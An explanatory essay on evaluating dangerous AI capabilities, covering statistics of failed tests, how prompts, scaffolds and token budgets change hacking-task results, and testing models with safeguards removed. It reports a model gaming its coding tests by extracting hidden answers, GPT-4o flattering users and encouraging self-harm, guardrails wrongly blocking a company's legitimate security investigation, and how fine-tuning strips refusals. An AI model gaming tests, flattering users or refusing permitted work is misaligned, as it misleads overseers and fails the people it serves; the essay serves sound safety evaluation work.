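Most realistic tasks require several abilities, and lacking one is enough to fail. If a model manages the three steps of a task 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, it completes the whole task about 8% of the time. Raising the weak step to 90% would raise the total to about 73%. But a tester who sees only the 8% can't tell which step is weak, or that only one is.

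*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to work out which ability an AI system lacks from its pattern of results across tasks. In its example, a simulated agent has to fetch a reward from behind a wall. The agent needs to understand that the reward still exists when it is out of sight (object permanence), remember which wall to look behind, and find its way there. One failure doesn't show which of these abilities was missing. But if the agent does well on other tasks with difficult routes, and on others that demand a lot of memory, the most likely explanation is that it lacks object permanence.

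To use the method, testers describe each task by its demands, such as the distance to the reward or how long it stays out of sight. They then specify how abilities and demands affect performance. In a simple version, the chance of managing one component depends on the gap between the two:

P(component) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand)).

The agent's chance of success is 50% when its ability equals the task's demand, and rises towards 100% as ability exceeds demand. When a task needs several abilities, the testers multiply the probabilities for each, because good navigation can't make up for being unable to see. A computer then estimates the ability levels that would best explain the agent's results, and how uncertain those estimates are.

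Burden and colleagues split into two teams to test the method. One team invented 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other tried to describe those agents from their results alone. The descriptions were correct in about 75% of cases. The method was particularly good at diagnosing agents that had object permanence but failed because of another specific weakness, so it can be possible to tell why an agent failed if the tests are varied enough.

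The method did not detect agents that imitated object permanence with a simple rule, such as going to where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The team had not included the type of task in its description, so the method counted failures on other types of task as evidence that the agent lacked the ability altogether.

In the invented test, the testers could vary how hard the network's passwords are to find, how many machines the model has to cross, and which backup software it encounters at the end. If the model failed only with unfamiliar software, they would know which part of the attack a human accomplice would have to supply.

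### What fifty failures rule out

Suppose testers make 50 attempts at a dangerous task and the model fails every time. If p is its chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes such a result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any success rate above about 6%. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts this upper bound at roughly 3/n after n attempts without a success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests and calculates that lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 attempts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

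Rates below 6% can still be dangerous if an attacker is able to try many times.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 50 attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 61% | More than 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 10% |

If the true success rate were 1%, the testers would probably see no successes, but someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly get at least one.

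The bound also applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. Fifty thousand refusals in plain English would not have shown how the model behaved in Morse code. Kaur points out that harmful outputs might be concentrated in conditions that the test almost never samples but that are common in use, in which case a clean result puts no bound on the harm in use.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the 50 attempts consist of ten at each of five prompts, one badly written prompt can spoil ten of them. Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 50 attempts count as about 26 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 6% to about 11%. If every attempt at a given prompt had the same result, the 50 would count as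 only five, and the bound would be 45%. Kaur calls the correction a first-order approximation. Kaur also warns against counting each question from an expert who adapts to the answers as a separate attempt, since the whole series of questions is one attempt.

Attackers can't assume that attempts are independent either. A success rate of 1% might mean that the model has a 1% chance on each attempt against any network, or that one network in a hundred is easy for it and the others are impossible. In the second case, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts on a single randomly chosen network would have only a 1% chance of getting in.

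The attacker also has to recognise a success. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) distinguishes the chance that at least one of N answers is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^N, from the chance that the user ends up with a correct one. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are correct, and the user has a check that accepts all the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the check will accept about ten correct ones and 50 wrong ones, so the first answer to pass has only a 17% chance of being correct. In the experiments in *Large Language Monkeys*, more attempts raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once above 95%, but the common methods of picking out the right answer stopped improving before 100 attempts. A hacker may not have this problem, since running an attack program shows whether it works, but someone with 1,000 recipes for a dangerous chemical may have no safe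 way of finding the one that works.

### Failures in tasks with several steps

For longer tasks, how much a record of only failures shows depends on what the model loses when an attempt fails. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a four-step task. They gave each model ten tries at each step, starting from the beginning of that step, and each model failed all 40 tries. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to calculate, with 97.5% confidence, how many attempts someone could make before the chance of completing the whole task rises above 1%. It counts each try at a single step as one attempt.

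The record covers 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only ten if the model keeps the steps it has completed. This is because ten failures at every step are still compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at each. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is about 1 in 17,000. A model that keeps its progress doesn't need them in a row, so in 169 attempts it would almost certainly get the four successes it needs.

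Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present this as a conditional calculation, not a finding about Gemini. It assumes that success at a step is no more likely in use than in the test, whatever has happened before, and that there are no other routes to the goal. The result can be far too low if successes have a common cause. Suppose a hidden factor is present in 5% of campaigns, and every attempt succeeds in those campaigns and fails in the rest. Testing each step separately would show a 5% success rate, and multiplying the rates for a two-step task would give 0.25%, but the task would actually succeed 5% of the time.

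### How much a failure should change a belief

A failed test is still evidence, even though it sets no upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart say that a failure doesn't by itself give strong evidence that an ability is missing, but this depends on how likely a capable model would have been to pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the dependence explicit:

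P(capable | failed) = P(failed | capable) × P(capable) / P(failed).

Suppose that before the test there is a 30% chance that the model is capable, and that an incapable model always fails. If a capable model would fail 60% of the time, because the prompt is poor or the budget small, the probability after a failure is

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.88 ≈ 20%.

If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.015 / 0.715, or about 2%. A failure therefore justifies much more confidence that the model lacks the ability when the test is good at bringing that ability out.

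Testers therefore need an estimate of how often a capable model fails. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same test on a model already known to have the ability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but hardly ever publish how often their tests detect the ability in them. The control has to resemble the model under test, though. If testers have trained the control to display the ability readily, it will tend to pass more easily than a model in which the ability is hard to bring out, so a high detection rate could give false confidence.

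Repeating the test helps only if it could fail for different reasons each time. Two independent failures on the better test would lower the probability from 30% to about 0.1%, but a second run with the same misleading prompt would hardly change it.

Whether 2% is low enough depends on the stakes. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing a dangerous model would be L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to L. If L is 100, the probability of danger must be at most about 1%, so even the better test would not justify release, though it would if L were 20.

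Kaur also argues that a clean record can be strong evidence about how common a harmful output is. After 520 prompts with no harmful output, the odds that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1% are about 14 times higher than before. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the odds are only 1.3 times higher. But rule-out claims usually concern whether the model can produce the output at all. On that question, Kaur considers one reproducible example far more informative than a clean record, because a model that produces the output very rarely would probably have had a clean record too.

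### Successes that need checking

The Bayesian calculation assumed that an incapable model never passes, but it may pass by repeating memorised answers or taking a shortcut. Suppose that a capable model fails the test 60% of the time, as before, and that an incapable one has a 1% chance of passing in one of these ways. A pass then raises the probability that the model is capable from 30% to about 94%. If the incapable model's chance of passing is 20%, the probability rises only to 46%.

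Doubts about a pass are usually easier to settle than doubts about a failure. The testers have a record of how the model passed, and they can close any loophole or change the question and rerun the test. After a failure, they have to look for a method that may not have been discovered yet.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found doubtful passes when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives models over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports detecting more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task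 forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests.

METR's estimate changed enormously with the treatment of these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
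| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Evaluators usually count an attempt that uses a shortcut as a failure. This can underestimate the model, which might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting the attempt as a success can overestimate the model, since the shortcut may work only in the test. Leaving these attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

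How testers should score a run in which the model cheats also depends on which ability they want to measure. A model that steals the answer to a programming problem hasn't shown that it can write the program, but it has shown some skill at getting round a computer's protections, so the run could reasonably count as a failure in a test of programming and a partial success in a test of hacking. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change in either might have changed the estimates again.

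METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this conclusion on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

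## How much do results change with prompts, tools and computing budget?

METR thought that small changes to its scaffold's prompts or the wording of its tasks could have altered how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Researchers measure such effects by keeping the model the same and changing the prompt, tools, scaffold, number of attempts or token budget. An ordinary customer can make most of these changes without breaking any rules or touching the safeguards. Some make no measurable difference, but with others, a model often completes a task that it never completed before.

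### Five ways to improve a finished model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They sorted them into five kinds:

- tools, such as teaching a model to use a web browser
- prompting, such as including solved examples or asking for reasoning in steps
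- scaffolding, which structures the model's work and passes information between copies of it
- solution choice, which means generating several answers and picking one to submit
- data, which means producing more or better material for fine-tuning.

A ten-point improvement in mathematics is hard to compare with a ten-point improvement in general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement without the technique. If C is the computing power that went into the model, and C′ is what it would take to train an equally good model without the technique, then

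compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned an existing model to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering program. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the computing power of the original training. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3, which had taken about 21 times as many arithmetic operations to train as the existing model (about 3.1 × 10²³ compared with 1.5 × 10²²). Davidson and colleagues therefore put the gain as equivalent to increasing the training compute more than 20 times. On another set of questions the gain was equivalent to more than 7 times the compute, and in translation Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though it had a translator.

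Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5 on at least some tasks, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. The computing needed to run the model varied much more. Toolformer's tools added almost none, asking for step-by-step reasoning made answers up to ten times longer, and generating 100 solutions and having a second model rate them took about 200 times as much computing as generating one.

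These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and calculated the gains from other researchers' published results, often using only two or three data points. They warn that those researchers may have picked benchmarks on which their techniques did especially well. A gain can also be large because extra training does little for a particular task, even if the technique itself doesn't help much. One estimate, for a mathematics test, was 1.2 million, and they say that some estimates in that group seem implausibly high. The measure doesn't work when the model can't attempt the task without the technique, as with an agent that runs laboratory equipment.

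The review covers models from 2023 and earlier. Current models often come with reasoning and tool use built in, but tools can still matter a great deal. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, compares models answering directly with agents that can search a frozen collection of evidence. On one group of tasks, accuracy rose from near zero to about two-thirds with tools, though the effect varied greatly between tasks. The collection didn't contain the answers, so the agents must have made better use of the evidence. Raising the message limit from 15 to 30 and then 50 also improved most models' results. Claude models gained the most, and GPT models levelled off earlier.

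### Token budgets in hacking tests

AISI has studied the effect of token budgets most closely in hacking. It worked with the security company Irregular on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps in which the model acts. Both used a form of compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a long run so that the model can keep track of them.

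In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones. AISI explains that extra budget used to make little difference because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, but that recent models could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

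An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because it takes many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI cautions that it had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

Longer attacks need even larger budgets. The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network attack on which AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten runs each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. For three older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, the averages are based on 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five runs up to 100 million, so their averages above 10 million tokens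 are less certain.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from AISI, examined how five models' results on this network changed with the token budget. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, apparently because it had reached the limit of its skill, and Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top. According to *More compute, more capability*, AISI's July 2026 summary of this research, no model completed the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks, and its readers might have concluded that none of the models could complete one.

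AISI keeps a low limit of 2.5 million tokens in its regular comparison of models on shorter hacking tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but explains that a fixed limit makes results comparable over time. Without it, recent models would succeed so often that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt only when AISI removed the limit.

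The July summary estimates how the token limit affects a model's time horizon, here the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon is about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour estimate deserves some caution because in May the longest task in the suite was estimated at only 12 hours. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from a large budget.

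Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more tokens on the same task from spending them on larger tasks, which would also take a person longer. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found a strong link between the time a skilled person would take and the fewest tokens that any agent had needed. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. On this trend, a week of work would take billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and in hacking those are often the ones most like a real attack.

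### An example of logarithmic growth

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with 1 million tokens per attempt, and each doubling of the budget adds five percentage points. With a budget of T tokens, it solves

S(T) = 20% + 5% × log₂(T / 1 million).

If a million tokens cost $0.20 and the model uses its whole budget, the results are:

| Token budget | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
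|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | $0.20 |
| 2 million | 25% | $0.40 |
| 8 million | 35% | $1.60 |
| 64 million | 50% | $12.80 |
| 4,096 million | 80% | $819 |

A tester who stops at 2 million tokens reports a 25% success rate, when someone else could get 50% for $12.80 per attempt. But each further gain takes more tokens. Going from 25% to 30% takes another 2 million, while going from 50% to 55% takes another 64 million. The formula must eventually fail, because it would otherwise give success rates above 100%.

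Testers can look at the end of the curve to see whether they stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and counted growth as weak if it was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth in this example is about 17 points per tenfold increase, so the score at any budget in the table is a lower bound on what the model can achieve. A flat curve is more reassuring, but a different scaffold might make it rise again.

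To help judge whether an attack is worth the money, Irregular also proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose that on one hard task a model succeeds on 1% of attempts costing $1 each, 30% of attempts costing $10 and 35% of attempts costing $100. The cost per success is $100, about $33 and about $286, respectively. The $10 budget is the best value, and a tester who tried only the $1 budget would overestimate what the attack costs. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks the cost per success fell and then rose in this way as the budget grew. Someone who needs only one success may still be willing to pay for the largest budget.

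### Results outside hacking

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same simple scaffold, with compaction and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it was told only that the scaffold had saved the answer.

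The gains below are averages across the six models, measured from the budget that published tests usually allow to the largest budget in the study. Where published tests use a range of budgets, the starting point is the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
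| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gains on the software benchmarks depend heavily on the starting token budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those benchmarks by about 25%. Scores from tests that allow 7 or 16 million tokens already include most of this improvement, which tests limited to 1 million miss.

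HealthBench is different because its usual budget is small, at 16,000 tokens, yet a budget hundreds of times larger hardly helped. All six models had levelled off within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues can't say why. The questions may depend on knowledge that a model either has or lacks, the program that marks the answers may not detect further improvement, or the scaffold may not suit the task.

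*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench with BOTS v1, in which an agent investigates a security incident as a defender would. Larger budgets raised success on Cybench, though unevenly. On BOTS v1, extra spending and tool use brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some of its competitors. So even within computer security, the effect of a larger budget on one task doesn't predict its effect on another.

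*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions improved throughout, but beyond a certain budget each tenfold increase added less than the one before. After that point, starting a new attempt was a better use of tokens than continuing the old one.

### Why checking matters

AISI found the largest gains in tasks where an agent can check its own work. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. An agent attacking a server can see whether its login worked. A failed attempt uses tokens but rules something out, and the agent can stop when it succeeds. Without a check, the agent may not notice that it is wrong or may replace a correct answer with a worse one.

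In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, models that were told whether each answer was correct gained 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam by submitting again, compared with 9.3 points for models that were not told. This feedback made no statistically significant difference on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where the models could run code and so may already have been able to check much of their work.

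The scoring method hides some of the difficulty of choosing an answer. Where answers are either right or wrong, an attempt counts as a success once the model submits any correct answer, even if it later changes that answer. The curves therefore can't fall as the budget grows. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the condition without feedback, results were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it.

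Several short attempts can succeed where one long attempt fails. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a whole computing budget on one attempt with dividing it among ten, and counted the divided budget as successful if any of the ten succeeded. Dividing the budget raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted any answer above a certain score as a success, and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath the rate rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with a divided budget. A user would get the full benefit only by recognising the best of the ten answers.

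This makes it risky to apply hacking results to other kinds of misuse. Larger computing budgets might help less with a dangerous chemical than with an attack program, because the chemical is harder to check. But a weak result with one scaffold wouldn't establish that, and AISI considers it an open question where extra computing power reliably helps.

### One model, two harnesses

Changing the scaffold can raise a model's score while lowering the cost. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a series of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to work out the rules and goals without instructions (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the higher one with a custom adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives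 them as 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9%, at about $19,000.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

TNW's news article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That was 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. For games solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, runs in the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. The extra points therefore can't have come from a larger token budget.

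OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes turning on retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with both settings on.

On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably under one set of conditions, so the 99.9% is good evidence that Astra can play games of this kind. The 62.7% was not a ceiling, because Astra lost most of the missing points to the harness's limits on what it could keep, not to a lack of skill at the games.

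The lower score is still valid, because Astra did perform at that level in the Standard harness, and a company that builds a product with similarly limited memory might get similar results. The Standard harness also allows a fairer comparison between models from different companies. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. Neither of Astra's scores shows how well it would handle unfamiliar problems outside these games, where the rules may change or mistakes may have serious consequences.

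### Old models and missing settings

Researchers often publish tests of models that are well behind the best available, and leave out the settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, first released May 2026) measured how common this is. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large database of academic work for papers on language models published since 2022 and found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 tested a named model on a task in medicine, law, coding, education, science or a related field. They used a language model to extract the details from each paper and checked a sample by hand.

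One study compared the best model in each paper it reviewed with the best model publicly available at the time of the paper's tests. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, a larger difference than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the considerably stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested and available models grew by about 4 points a year.

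Uncertain dates make the size of this gap doubtful. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text gave the date of their tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If the researchers tested earlier than that, the calculation may wrongly count a better model as available when it had not yet been released. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who state their test dates may also be more careful than most in other ways, so the typical gap could lie between the two figures.

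The findings on settings don't depend on dates in this way. Among full-text papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. Yet in about 52.5% of all abstracts, the conclusions were about AI in general rather than the models tested. A report that "AI" fails at some task may therefore describe an old model that answered a single plain question without tools.

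Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small shortfalls can compound. If nine choices each preserve 95% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, 63% remains. If each preserves 90%, 39% remains. They acknowledge that real settings interact and can compensate for one another, so these figures are not estimates of the actual loss.

The study didn't rerun any of the tests, so it doesn't show how many conclusions would change with a better model or better settings. For example, a model from 2024 and its successor might fail a task for the same reason. The analysis also did not confirm the expectation that papers with negative conclusions test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The study therefore gives no grounds for dismissing negative results in particular, but it does show that many papers leave out details readers need to judge how far a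 result applies.

### What any user could change

These changes differ in how much they demand of the user.

| Change | What the user needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasoning in steps | Access to the model | A compute-equivalent gain of about 9 on two sets of mathematics problems, with a 2022 model |
| Turn on retained reasoning and compaction | Software that connects to the model and supports these settings | GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% instead of 62.7% |
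| Raise the token budget | A ready-made scaffold and about $10 per attempt | Models solve a further 8% of AISI's hacking tasks |
| Make ten attempts | A way to recognise the best answer | 61% instead of 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, for the same total budget |
| Build a better scaffold | Programming skill and time | GPT-4 Turbo exploits 71% of memory flaws instead of 5% |
| Fine-tune the model | Suitable data, some expertise and access to fine-tuning | Toolformer beats a model trained with 20 times the computing power |

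The first four changes need little or no specialist skill. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and general, so someone who put more effort into a particular task could probably get better results than they did. Testers who leave these changes out underestimate what both ordinary customers and determined attackers can do. As tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford budgets that only well-funded groups can afford now.

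Copying a better scaffold takes much less skill than inventing one. Davidson and colleagues mention AutoGPT, a free program that turned GPT-4 into a simple agent and was the most popular new project on a major code-sharing site in April 2023. Anyone who could install it benefited from its developers' work. Improvements like this can appear after a model's release, which suggests that developers should leave a safety buffer by introducing protections before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous.

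The computing power needed for fine-tuning is cheap. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Fine-tuning at 1% of that would cost $500,000, and at 0.01%, which some techniques stay below, it would cost $5,000. Labour can cost more. One technique for checking mathematical reasoning relied on people to label 800,000 steps, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each. An attacker may need far less labour, since retraining a model to stop refusing is different from teaching it something new.

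## How much do results change when safeguards are removed or the model is retrained?

An attacker who retrains a model may want it to stop refusing, to get better at something dangerous, or both. Testers can do the same retraining first and measure how much the results change. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this at OpenAI with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

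### What a refusal is evidence of

The score of 0 fairly summarized how the released model responded, but it did not measure what the model knew. Harding and Sharadin's distinction between attempts and successes implies that a model that knew everything about pathogens would score the same as one that knew nothing if both refused every question. The refusals do show that the safeguard worked on those questions when asked in that way.

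Refusals can also stop people with legitimate purposes. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that guardrails on models such as Claude Opus wrongly flagged this work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. These refusals are not good evidence that Claude Opus was bad at analysing hacking tools.

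Testers who want to measure ability therefore prefer a "helpful-only" version of the model, which its developer has trained not to refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so this version may not exist until the developer makes it. Making it changes the weights, which could also change what the model can do. A sensible check is to compare the two versions on harmless questions, where they should do about equally well. Wallace and colleagues brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving the model's performance on GPQA, a set of science questions.

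A model labelled "without guardrails" or "low-refusal" may still refuse requests. According to Bowen and colleagues, Meta described some of its hacking tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused, and Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without making clear how often they refused. A low score from a model that refuses half the questions has the same problem as the 0, though to a lesser degree.

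### The case for reporting both results

Bowen and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, want companies to test their most advanced models both with and without safeguards, and to report both results. Tests without safeguards estimate the harm someone could do after getting past them, whether with a jailbreak, through a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, or by stealing the weights. Tests with safeguards estimate the harm that person could do with the product as sold. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so these tests too give only a lower bound on the harm. Each pair of results supports a different decision:

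| | With safeguards, the model consistently refuses | With safeguards, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, testers find no dangerous ability | Probably safe to offer online or to publish with its weights | May be safe to release now, but the developer needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable model |
| Without safeguards, testers find a dangerous ability | May be safe as a restricted online service, but the developer should not publish the weights and must protect them from theft | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

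The upper row is based on a failure to find something, so it has all the weaknesses of a failed test. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend a safety margin.

The row a model belongs in also depends on how much ability counts as dangerous. Bowen and colleagues tested four models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry with about 400 multiple-choice questions. The questions were mild enough that the released versions almost never refused. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then turned the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three models with 10–15%.

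If a score of 60% counts as dangerous, GPT-4o belongs in the bottom right of the table, o1 in the bottom left, and the other two in the top left. If only scores above 80% count as dangerous, all four belong in the top row, and GPT-4o's weak refusals matter mainly as a warning about its successors. The compliance figures are rough, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six. Bowen and colleagues offer them as an illustration, not as an assessment of the four models.

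One objection to testing both abilities and refusals is that a developer needs to show only that a model can't do anything dangerous or that its refusals are completely reliable. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing both also helps companies and governments prepare for more capable models and for safeguards that fail. The objection would be sound if either argument for safety were certain, but in practice both are uncertain enough that a developer has good reason to want the other as a backup. A separate worry is that a helpful-only version would be worth stealing, which Bowen and colleagues would handle with strict security and limited access.

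A review of company practice in early 2025 found that few companies reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so in detail for o1. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, while Anthropic concentrated on versions with few refusals. Outside testers, including METR and AISI, mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they couldn't get any other version. That has changed at least in part. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards of the two OpenAI models it tested on Zero Energy.

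### When anyone can download the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month and that OpenAI could not recall. Anyone who has the weights can switch off external filters and train the model on whatever they like, and the developer can't see them doing it.

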